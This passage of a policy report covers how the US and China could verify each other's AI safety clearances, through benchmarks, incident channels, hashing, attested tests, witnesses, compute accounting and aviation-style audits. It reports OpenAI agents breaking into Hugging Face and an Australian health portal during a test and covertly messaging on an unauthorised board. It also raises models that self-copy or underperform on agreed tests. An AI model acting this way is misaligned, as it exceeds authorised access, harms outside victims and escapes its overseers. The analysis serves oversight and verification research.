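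In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities. That was less than a point above Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's score but well below Mythos 5's 78%. Z.ai is reporting on its own product, but outsiders can partly check how reliable its testing is. It reported ExploitBench scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, and the British and American institutes had published 24% and 32%. Z.ai's testing therefore appears sound, unless it took its figures from the institutes. If so, GLM-5.3 performs close to Mythos Preview, which scored 57% in CAISI's test, although the two tests may have used different settings.

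Once the weights are public, any laboratory can run the 41 ExploitBench tasks to check the 54.4% score. It can also measure how easily further training removes the new safeguards. If it saved answers from Z.ai's online service during the two-week delay, it can check whether the delay changed anything. It can't see what the security partners found, or what result would have persuaded Z.ai to keep the weights private permanently.

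The delay could help defenders repair software before attackers got the model. Z.ai claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 after release. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to stay registered while they use the models most capable of such attacks.

CAISI would be an obvious choice to check the company's score, but as of November it was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. A Chinese model much stronger at hacking than those CAISI had reported on in July may therefore have had no public American assessment.

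### Who can test whose models

Testers can evaluate a model more thoroughly when they have its weights. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3, Moonshot had launched the model but not yet published its weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only a selective set of tests and based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark. CAISI could download the weights of GLM-5.2, and it ran nine ability benchmarks on that model as well as tests of hijacking and safeguards.

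Chinese testers are nearly always in the weaker position with the best American models. They can download OpenAI's gpt-oss, but they can use the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic only through services the companies control. The provider can see a tester's questions, close the account or change the model from one day to the next. Washington's restrictions on Mythos and Fable in June showed that a government can also end a foreign evaluation overnight.

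Washington can check the models released under China's oversight much better than Beijing can check those released under America's. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* lists two advantages of open weights: people can inspect the models and can run them entirely on American hardware. Chinese officials may ask why their companies should keep giving a rival these advantages for so little in return.

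By July, Beijing was considering limits on AI exports. *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), a report by the risk consultancy RANE, describes talks about export restrictions or licences that might cover open-weight as well as closed models, and about making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. Such an offence could also deter engineers from talking to foreign evaluators. According to Gradient Flow, the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the Jamestown Foundation likewise expected that Beijing might treat open models differently according to their risk.

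China had new AI export controls by the end of October. Concordia AI described them as "not the end of open weight", which suggests that foreigners will still be able to download and test many Chinese models. How much those tests prove will depend on which models the controls hold back. If officials license only the weaker ones for export, an American laboratory could test every Chinese model it can obtain, find nothing alarming and still know nothing about the strongest. The results would look more reassuring than before because the dangerous models would no longer be available to test.

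### Two incidents and American oversight

Because so few American models have downloadable weights, Beijing has to judge American oversight partly by failures that become public. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case. OpenAI's agents attacked the company from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

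METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Hugging Face, the victim, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 for its own investigation, according to Axios, because safeguards kept leading American models from helping.

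The victim made the attack public four days before the developer traced it to its own agents. VOA's account of both incidents credits no American agency with discovering the attack and gives no date for when OpenAI told the US government. Officials may have known more than they said. If the attack counted as a critical safety incident under California law, OpenAI would normally have had to report it to the state by early August, but the public might never see the report.

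Even less is public about the OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Australian health data portal. VOA doesn't report who first noticed it or whether OpenAI warned the Australian government before Australia made it public. VOA again mentions no American agency that caught the intrusion.

American officials probably couldn't see what OpenAI's agents were doing, and neither incident suggests that they covered for the company. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers, and nothing public suggests that its staff watch a company's internal experiments as they happen. A Chinese analyst should therefore give little weight to official American silence about a company's unreleased systems. Both breaches had victims who could raise the alarm, but a model that learned to copy itself within its developer's own data centre might go unnoticed outside the company.

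During a routine test of hacking ability, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it published the finding. Because AISI reported a failure in its own laboratory, foreigners have some reason to believe its other reports. Reporting a failure that embarrassed the American government would be a harder test of its independence.

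## Measures that would make a regulator's evidence more credible

UK AISI gave foreigners a reason to believe its other findings when it published a failure in its own laboratory. Regulators in China and the United States could produce this kind of evidence deliberately, and much of it wouldn't require either country to hand over a model. The least demanding measures have the regulator publish more about work it already does, and the most demanding put monitoring devices in data centres and let outsiders question staff. Each measure can help meet at least one of the five conditions for a clearance to count as evidence, but a determined state can get around all of them.

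### Publishing refusals as well as approvals

A regulator could publish each year which dangers its rules cover, how it tests for them, how many models it examined, and how many it refused or penalised. It already has this information. China publishes its test standard and its approvals but not its refusals, and American officials publish almost nothing about the models they test.

A statement of scope would show whether the regulator looks for breaches of the agreed red lines. No such statement exists for the military understanding from Shenzhen. According to TechRadar, the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major military actions and how much human participation is enough. Until each publishes its answer, neither can say what would count as a breach by the other.

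A useful description of the tests would include the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, the result that leads the regulator to refuse a model, and whether the testers first removed the model's trained refusals. Washington has good reasons to keep its cyber benchmark secret, but it could describe the types of task without publishing the tasks themselves, or publish old tests once it has replaced them.

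A regulator's evidence would be more credible if it reported how many models failed at the first attempt and what happened to them, as well as how many it refused. Suppose a regulator examined 140 models for their ability to help with biological weapons, and twelve failed at first. Nine of those passed after the companies made changes, companies withdrew two, and the regulator refused one. If it reported only the refusal, it would look lenient. First attempts matter because some offices, like the one in Beijing, coach applicants until they pass.

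A record of refusals is more informative than a list of approvals because approvals look the same whether the regulator is strict or approves everyone. Suppose Beijing thinks an American regulator is equally likely to be strict, clearing 95% of compliant developers and 30% of violators, or to clear everyone. Beijing should then expect it to clear 97.5% of compliant developers and 65% of violators, which makes a compliant developer only 1.5 times as likely as a violator to be cleared. If published refusals convinced Beijing that the regulator was strict, that ratio would rise to about 3.2 without any improvement in the tests.

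Foreign analysts also need to know how many applications the regulator received, because they can't draw any conclusion from the number of approvals alone. A strict regulator that wrongly refuses 5% of compliant developers would approve 100 of them in a row less than 1% of the time. An analyst who sees 100 approvals from 100 applications should therefore suspect that the regulator approves everything.

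The regulator also has to give reasons when it refuses to approve a model, since a refusal over missing paperwork isn't evidence about weapons. But announcing that a company's model was too good at designing pathogens could show thieves which company to target. The regulator could wait six months or leave out the name, but foreigners can't check a refusal that doesn't name the company. Penalties are easier to check, because a company that has paid a large fine often has to tell its investors and may appeal.

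A government can stage refusals, and its own secret programme would never appear in the disclosed figures because nobody would submit it. Disclosure therefore gives a rival better evidence about coverage and the regulator's willingness to report companies, but hardly any about the state's own conduct.

### Talks that need no trust

A foreign expert can talk to the regulator's staff and find out whether they understand the danger they are testing for, which published figures don't show. Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, sets out the reasoning behind such talks, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". The two sides compare threats and testing methods, and each then does what serves its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus.

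If Chinese officials say that they take a risk very seriously and test for it, the Americans can't simply believe them. But Sheehan argues that dialogue often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and put effort into safeguards. The Americans then have more confidence in what the Chinese understand, without having to trust their intentions. Together with a realistic view of China's interests, this helps them predict what China might do. If the two sides have no information about each other's testing, Sheehan expects leaders in both countries to assume that the other is neglecting safety to win the race.

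An American tester might ask a Chinese colleague how his institute checks whether a model can help someone make a virus. A scientist who has run the tests can explain why the team removed the model's refusals, which questions turned out to be useless, and what result surprised everyone, whereas an official with a prepared statement can repeat what the Chinese safety framework says about biological risks. The scientist's answers are hard to fake for a whole afternoon, especially in front of people who do the same work.

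These conversations can reveal too much because, Sheehan warns, working out how to test for an ability is in some areas close to working out how to build it. He would share techniques that help safety far more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If even that seems too risky, the talks could stick to general approaches. He also opposes trading safety measures for looser American controls on chip exports, because he thinks a government that adopts safeguards as a reluctant concession won't make them work.

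The value of the talks depends on who attends. MacCarthy and Schonander want regular contact between specialists from the relevant agencies, accompanied by officials senior enough to act on what they hear. They mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, the Politburo member who ranks above the CAC. They also quote Paul Triolo, who thinks this would help only if both sides also brought people with laboratory-level expertise. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) recommend more scientists in the unofficial talks and a key role for the American national laboratories, including the Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia. Sandia published the paper and so has an interest in the recommendation, but the laboratories do have the weapons experts that a foreign ministry lacks.

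Technical talks mainly give a rival evidence about the regulator's skill. They are weak evidence that anyone uses that skill, because a government could send its best scientists to the meetings and leave the assessments to an overworked provincial office. They also don't help rule out state-backed breaches, because someone who can explain in detail how to test a model for hacking ability would be just as useful to a secret programme that wants such a model.

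### What allied institutes learned from joint tests

Testers who trust each other still get different results from the same model. The United States, Britain, Singapore and other countries launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, without China. Its members have since run several joint tests to find out why results differ.

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Their scores on a set of primary-school maths problems differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed answers of different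 lengths. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the differences were larger and came from deliberate choices. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, and it scored 82.7 out of 100. With simpler instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If an agreement had set a red line at 80 on this test, only the American result would have shown the model crossing it.

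Allies whose test results differ can treat the gap as a software problem, but if Chinese and American testers differed by nine points on a test of hacking ability, each side might suspect the other of hiding something. The network's experts discussed two remedies: registering the details of an experiment before running it, and agreeing in advance on how to report negative results.

Language is another source of disagreement. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise tested AI agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in 57% of tasks in English but only 47% in Farsi. A weaker model leaked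 sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers suspect that it was too incompetent in Farsi to follow the malicious instructions. If so, this apparent safety would disappear as the model improved. A Chinese clearance based on questions in Chinese may therefore be poor evidence of how the same model behaves in English, and American tests in English may be poor evidence of how it behaves in Chinese.

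In the hacking part of the third exercise, Britain, the European Union's AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time:

- Removing a single tool or rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect.
- Doubling the amount of text a model could process per task, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), produced almost no extra successes.
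- Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, clearly hurt one of the models. The statistical analysis and the summary disagree about which one.

Chance also had a large effect. On the easier set of 79 tasks, the two models solved 39 and 45 in some attempts but not others, so a regulator that tried each task once could easily have missed an ability the model had. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

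The test environments contained faults, which is the most worrying finding for anyone who relies on clearances. Records showed signs of technical problems, such as missing files or services that didn't respond, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions named the wrong file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Seah and colleagues think the tasks were still solvable, but that the faults may have made the models look weaker than they were. A regulator with a faulty test environment could clear a dangerous model in good faith, and a rival who saw only the final score couldn't tell.

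Neither the United States nor China is named as a participant in the second or third exercise. The hacking tests did use software that CAISI had published and that Chinese institutes could also download.

### A trial with one open-weight model

American and Chinese testers could start with a similar exercise of their own. Neither side would have to reveal a private model, and they could complete it in a few months:

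1. Both sides choose an open-weight model, preferably an older one from a third country, and record exactly which version they will use.
2. They agree on a set of tasks. Public hacking puzzles would do, since their solutions are already known.
3. They write down the temperature, the token limit, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the gap in results that would count as disagreement.
4. Each side runs the tests in its own laboratory and sends the other a sealed copy of its results before either opens them.
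5. They exchange logs and look for the cause of any disagreement.

The trial needs enough attempts to distinguish real differences from chance. If each side made 790 attempts, ten at each of 79 tasks, chance would produce a gap larger than five points in fewer than 5% of trials. With only 100 attempts each, chance could plausibly explain gaps of up to 14 points.

A second round could measure skill directly. An institute that both sides accept, perhaps Singapore's, would make 20 copies of the model and secretly train ten of them to solve a harmless kind of puzzle only after they receive a certain phrase. Each side would then say which copies had the hidden ability. If the Chinese testers found nine of the ten, their true detection rate for this kind of problem would probably lie between 55% and almost 100%. That range is wide, but it is better than the guess of 70% in the earlier worked example.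 The testers' answers on the ten unaltered copies would show how often they raise false alarms.

Singapore and South Korea have tried a related approach. They agreed on the scoring criteria for a test of whether agents leak private data, but built their test environments separately to see whether this changed the results. Both learned about testing and about running a joint exercise, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*.

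Such a trial exposes how well a state's testers can get a model to perform. As the reading test showed, this skill can raise a score by almost ten points, so a state might hold back its best methods. It could also assemble an elite team for the trial that never works on ordinary clearances. Good results would show Washington that China has capable testers, but not that those testers see the models that matter.

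### Warning each other about incidents

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could provide evidence of whether a government reports bad news, which is a different condition. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions were whether the text defined an incident and "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) has one sentence on the channel and doesn't define an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

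The channel can't work until both countries have the domestic reporting duties that Triolo called for, because a government can't pass on what it doesn't know. He told VOA that the two governments then have to agree on a threshold above which they notify each other. He expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, at existing safety institutes or at new regulators. He also suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

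Reporting deadlines are inconsistent. Most Chinese network operators have four hours to report an incident and AI developers in California normally have 15 days, while the US has no general federal duty to report. A reporting duty also has to specify when the deadline starts to run. In the Hugging Face case, if the duty had begun when the developer knew, the US government would have heard nothing from OpenAI for nine days after the attack started. If it had begun when a victim discovered an attack by unknown AI agents, the warning could have come earlier, but it wouldn't have named the source.

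A workable threshold for reporting incidents might have two levels. Companies would tell their own government within a day about any agent that broke into a system outside the company. That government would tell its rival if the system was in the rival's country, or if copies of the agent were still running somewhere nobody controlled. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, the message should quickly reach both leaders.

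The other country can partly check notifications, unlike most of what a regulator says, because it often discovers intrusions by itself. Suppose American companies find ten break-ins by Chinese agents over two years, and Beijing had reported eight of them before it knew that the Americans had noticed. Washington could then estimate that China reports about 80% of such incidents. The estimate would be too high if the incidents China kept quiet about were harder to discover. Even so, no other measure requiring so little effort would produce a track record on honesty.

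Notification exposes a state's weaknesses, since an honest report explains what the agent did and which defences failed. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects this information. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government that was attacking could use the channel to call the attack an accident. The channel also would not reveal a secret programme that worked as planned, because there would be no failure to report.

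According to The Straits Times, the two presidents are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle some of these details.

### Fingerprints that stop anyone swapping the model or the report

A rival that receives a favourable test report may wonder whether the report covers the model the company actually uses, and whether someone has rewritten the report since. A cryptographic hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from a file by a standard formula, can help. The same file always gives the same string, but even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string.

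Before a test, the regulator would calculate the hash of the model's weights and write it into the report. After the test, it would calculate the hash of the finished report and publish both hashes with the date. If a dispute arose later, an examiner acceptable to both sides could recalculate the hashes from the stored model and report. If either hash differed from the published one, the examiner would know that someone had changed or replaced the file.

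A rival cannot learn anything about the weights from the hashes. A very short report is less safe, because a rival could hash "passed" and "failed" and see which one matches. The regulator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the report before hashing it, and keeping the number secret until the examination.

Hashing reports would take a state almost no effort, and it would let regulators delay publishing sensitive ones without making them less credible. A regulator could publish a report's hash today and the report itself in two years, when the model is obsolete. The officials writing the report would know that foreigners were going to read it, and their government couldn't secretly improve it after an accident, because the changed report wouldn't match the hash.

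A matching hash does not show that a report was true when it was hashed. A company can also submit one model, have its hash recorded, and run a different model for its customers. Even honest companies would need a new hash every time they retrained a model, and compressing a model also changes its hash.

### Evaluations on secure hardware

Attestation can tie the result more tightly to the model by producing a cryptographically signed record that a particular computation, such as a safety test, was run on that model. Some chips already have a protected mode in which they keep the data they are working on encrypted and can use a key stored inside the chip to sign a statement about the software they have loaded.

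The two governments would agree on a test program and publish its hash. The developer would load the weights into the protected part of the chip, where neither Beijing nor the computer's operator could read them. The chip would record the hashes of the model and the program, run the test, and sign the result. Beijing could then check the signature to confirm that a model with that hash got the reported score on the agreed test, without having to trust the American regulator.

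This would do much to ensure that findings arrive unaltered, but both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If an American company made it, Chinese officials would worry that Washington had a copy of the key, and American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach. They call for openly published chip designs and a way to scan a finished chip to check that it matches its design, though such scanning is still an open research problem. Another option is a small computing cluster that both sides guard.

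Correct signatures also don't ensure that the test measures what a model can do. A developer could train a model to do badly on the agreed questions while keeping the ability they are meant to detect, and the chip would still sign the low score.

### Witnesses from a third country

The regulator could run its normal test while a witness from a country acceptable to both sides was present. The witness would check the model's hash, watch the procedure, and confirm that the published result matched the one on the screen. A witness can also notice things that a signature wouldn't reveal, such as testers who seem uninterested or company engineers choosing the questions. This is a little less intrusive than direct access, because the rival's inspectors never touch the model and the witness doesn't run any tests.

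The regulator must not choose which tests the witness attends, because a regulator that falsified some tests would invite the witness only to the others. If the regulator clears 100 models a year and the witness picks 20 of them at random, each falsified test has a 20% chance of being witnessed. A regulator that falsified five tests would have about a two-thirds chance of a witness attending at least one of them.

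Witnesses see questions, answers and sometimes a company's unreleased product, so they would have to sign strict secrecy agreements, and the host country would probably vet them. It would be difficult to find a suitable country to supply witnesses. Britain is too close to Washington to satisfy Beijing. Singapore has led several of the network's exercises and has good relations with both powers, but it is small and might hesitate to accuse either. Two witnesses from countries with different loyalties would be more convincing than one.

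### The six layers, and the models nobody declared

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks, two for declared work and two for undeclared work. For declared work, the verifier checks that models and their outputs were produced as the state claims, and checks the results of the tests on them. For undeclared work, the verifier checks that the state has accounted for all the computing in its known data centres, and that it has no hidden ones. Hashes, signatures and witnesses help only with declared work. A state that wants to cheat will do so where verification is weakest. If a verifier would catch 95% of false claims about declared models but only 10% of hidden data centres, the state will build a hidden data centre, where the checks on declared models don't apply.

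To cover all four tasks, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they computed | Untrusted suppliers; many existing chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with what the state declared | Nobody has shown that the analysis works; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
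| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing took place | Unsolved technical problems; needs a separate trusted cluster for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report agreed kinds of violation in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Outsiders question staff and look for contradictions | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
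| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready because they need no new technology, and a government can begin intelligence work without the rival's consent. However, nobody knows how well these layers would work. Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, but whistleblower programmes and interviews could easily fail together if a project employed only a small, loyal staff.

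The three technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that a state could circumvent these layers until research and infrastructure progress substantially. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not gone through formal peer review.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, comes to a similar conclusion after rating the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms. He finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. If the work had begun when his paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

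Cruder methods already exist. Cloud companies keep billing records that show who used how many chips. Software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, though power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other workloads such as climate simulation.

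Ansari argues that devices don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces. Inspectors can see when somebody has broken an IAEA seal, for example.

With such devices, a verifier could roughly account for a data centre's computing. Suppose a known centre runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 1.8 million chip-days. The verifier would subtract the computing that declared projects needed, and any remainder would require an explanation, like plutonium missing from a nuclear plant's accounts. But if the measurements are accurate to 3%, the state could hide 54,000 chip-days, equivalent to 600 chips running for the whole period. That is less than the thousands of chips over several months that Baker and colleagues set out to detect, though it could be enough to remove an existing model's safeguards or train it for a forbidden purpose.

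### Which measures would change the worked example

In the earlier worked example, the regulator cleared 30% of company breaches and 95% of state-backed ones. Better measures could lower either rate.

| Chance that a company breach gets a clearance | Chance that a state-backed breach gets a clearance | Belief in compliance after a clearance | Remaining suspicion of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 86% | 11% |
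| 0.10 | 0.95 | 88% | 11% |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 89% | 7% |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 92% | 7% |

Better detection of company breaches cuts the chance of missing one by two thirds but raises belief only to about 88%. Reducing the chance of a clearance despite a state-backed breach to 0.60 raises belief slightly more, although the state would still be cleared more often than not after such a breach. This second measure has a greater advantage if all the suspicion is about the state, as with the military understanding. A clearance would then raise belief from 80% to about 86%, instead of leaving it unchanged.

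Talks, joint trials and incident reporting by companies could plausibly bring the 0.30 down to 0.10 by helping a willing regulator find more. Publishing refusals wouldn't change the true figure much, but it would give foreigners a reason to believe a low figure. Hashes and attested tests only make it harder for a government to falsify results, and it has no need to falsify them if the regulator never sees the forbidden model.

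Lowering the 0.95 to 0.60 would require someone outside the government's control to expose or block more than a third of the state-backed breaches that now go unnoticed. Among the measures that are ready, confidential whistleblowing, interviews and foreign intelligence could plausibly achieve this for a large programme with hundreds of staff. Witnesses could help if they were free to choose which sites to visit, which would amount to direct access. In the longer run, taps and sensors that account for a data centre's computing could achieve the same reduction without relying on anyone to come forward. For a small team that retrains an existing model on a few hundred chips, the figure would probably stay close to 0.95 whatever the two governments agreed.

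A suspicious government will resist chip accounting and whistleblower protection more than the other measures. Devices that account for every chip also reveal to a rival how much computing power the country has and where it is, and a programme that protects whistleblowers gives foreigners a legal way to hear from the country's scientists.

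## Having an international body certify national regulators

A government that refuses chip meters and foreign interviewers might still let an international body examine its regulator. The body would check whether the country has adequate AI rules and whether its officials enforce them, then decide whether to certify the country. This is jurisdictional certification, because the body certifies a jurisdiction rather than a company. The Beijing scientists proposed something similar, an audit of each country's regulations. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan.

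### How a state would gain or lose its certificate

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would write minimum standards together with national regulators, companies and academics. The standards would set out what a national regulator has to do. In the example they sketch, a certified state would require licences for three things:

- developing and deploying models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations;
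- companies that train models above a set amount of computing power;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

Under this scheme, developers would describe a model to their own regulator before creating it, whereas China's filing process begins at launch. The numbers are illustrative and already old. Wasil, Reed and colleagues noted in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that the most powerful models of 2024 used roughly ten times as many calculations.

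The IAIO would certify a state that had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them, and the state would keep its certificate only as long as both remained true. The IAIO couldn't fine anyone, so other countries would impose the penalty through their trade laws. Certified states would ban imports of products containing AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling them advanced chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start the scheme and let trade pressure bring in the rest.

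A stronger version would make these trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, which each government hopes another will make. Under this version, punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid it. But Trager and colleagues warn that if one key market left, others might follow and this version could collapse.

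The bans would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers can't stop a programmer from downloading an open-weight model the way they can stop a shipment of chips. A ban on Chinese AI would have to cover every product built on such a model, and the makers of those products often don't tell buyers which model they used.

### Why it might protect secrets

Under this plan, the national regulator examines a company's models and training methods, and the IAIO examines how the regulator works, so foreigners don't inspect the company itself. Trager and colleagues describe the regulator as a "firewall" between the company and the international body. A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, but the United States and China would presumably monitor their own.

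Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared its inspections to a lift company's, and remarked that a sign saying the building's owner had inspected the lift might not be as credible. With certification, the state is still in the owner's position, because its own regulator does the inspecting. The international body checks whether the regulator inspects competently.

Even with the firewall, the standards themselves can reveal secrets. If an American company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the licensing threshold should fall tenfold too. But to justify the change, the United States would have to tell its rivals that such a method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining it, though they concede that this would be less persuasive.

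### The military exclusion

The proposal covers only civilian AI, excluding anything built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues defend this on practical grounds, arguing that companies were developing nearly all of the most advanced models and that arms control is slow and often fails. They also hope that civilian rules will indirectly make military AI safer, since armed forces use civilian technology.

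The exclusion covers most state-backed breaches. If an army retrained a copy of a licensed model, for example, the IAIO would have no right to ask about the result. Even the rules for such work may be secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because governments often regulate them through unpublished documents, and an outsider can't tell whether an unpublished rule exists.

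### What aviation audits have changed

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. By January 2025 it had covered 187 of its 193 member states, according to ICAO. It audits only the authorities that supervise airlines and airports, not the airlines and airports themselves.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* describes an audit based on a standard list of questions, 790 in the 2020 edition, grouped under eight "critical elements". Five elements cover what a state has set up, such as laws, an authority and trained staff. The other three cover what it does with them: licensing, continued surveillance, and fixing the problems it finds. ICAO counts an answer as unsatisfactory if the state can't provide enough evidence for it. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions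 with a satisfactory answer.

ICAO publishes how well each state complies but keeps much of the evidence in a restricted online system. If it finds that a regulator is creating an immediate risk by letting an operator fly without meeting minimum requirements, it declares a "significant safety concern" and sends the technical details to every member state. It can also demand information between audits, and a state that doesn't answer can receive a bad finding for that alone.

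Other governments give the audits their force. The American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and Chinese law recognises foreign aircrew licences only if the requirements behind them meet those standards. The United States and China have therefore both accepted the principle of jurisdictional certification in aviation.

The evidence that the audits improve oversight is moderately encouraging. Across 159 states, the average score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. But scores rose by an average of 9.6 points on the five elements about setting up an oversight system, and by only 3.7 points on the three about using it. In West and Central Africa, the score reached 83% for aviation law but was still 36% for resolving safety problems.

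Among the states that ICAO audited more than once, scores rose in 50 and fell in 39. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be at least 50 rises about one time in seven by chance. The rises were, however, larger on average than the falls. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the programme began, but ICAO acknowledges that better technology and other safety measures contributed. A good audit score does not rule out a failure like the Boeing 737 MAX, where a regulator with plenty of laws and experts missed the critical problem.

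### What financial blacklists have changed

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, puts more emphasis on results. Experts from other governments read a country's laws, then visit to question officials, prosecutors and banks. The member states discuss the experts' report before the FATF publishes it.

The evaluators give each country two sets of grades. One set measures how closely its laws and regulations follow 40 recommendations. The other measures effectiveness, based on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money. A country with an excellent confiscation law that no court has ever used would get a good grade for the law and a poor one for the outcome.

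Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" and have to carry out an action plan. The worst go on a "black list", and the FATF asks its members to protect their banks from them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

Listing does change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were more likely to make financing terrorism a crime, largely because banks and investors put pressure on them. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but add that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

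Changes in behaviour are less certain. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted to stay anonymous and sent thousands of emails to company formation firms around the world. International standards require such firms to identify their customers, but nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, obeyed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

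American law on company ownership shows how quickly a grade can go out of date. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for failing to record who really owns companies. Congress passed a law to fix this, and the FATF raised the grade in March 2024. A year later, the Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners. An AI regulator could likewise keep its certificate after its enforcement weakened, so the international body would need to monitor it continuously, as ICAO does, as well as evaluate it every few years.

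The FATF has also treated powerful countries cautiously. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members didn't agree to Ukraine's requests that year to blacklist Russia. An AI body might be equally reluctant to fail the United States or China, because certified states would then have to stop buying from one of the two largest suppliers of AI.

### An audit of a hypothetical AI regulator

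*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses public searches to assess how well countries can cooperate and enforce rules across borders, counting such things as signed memorandums and membership of recognition schemes. These searches show which rules and agreements exist, but an auditor has to visit the regulator to learn whether anybody applies them.

Suppose a regulator has cleared 120 models in two years under an agreed red line on cyberattacks. Five auditors, from countries that both rivals accept, spend three weeks at the regulator.

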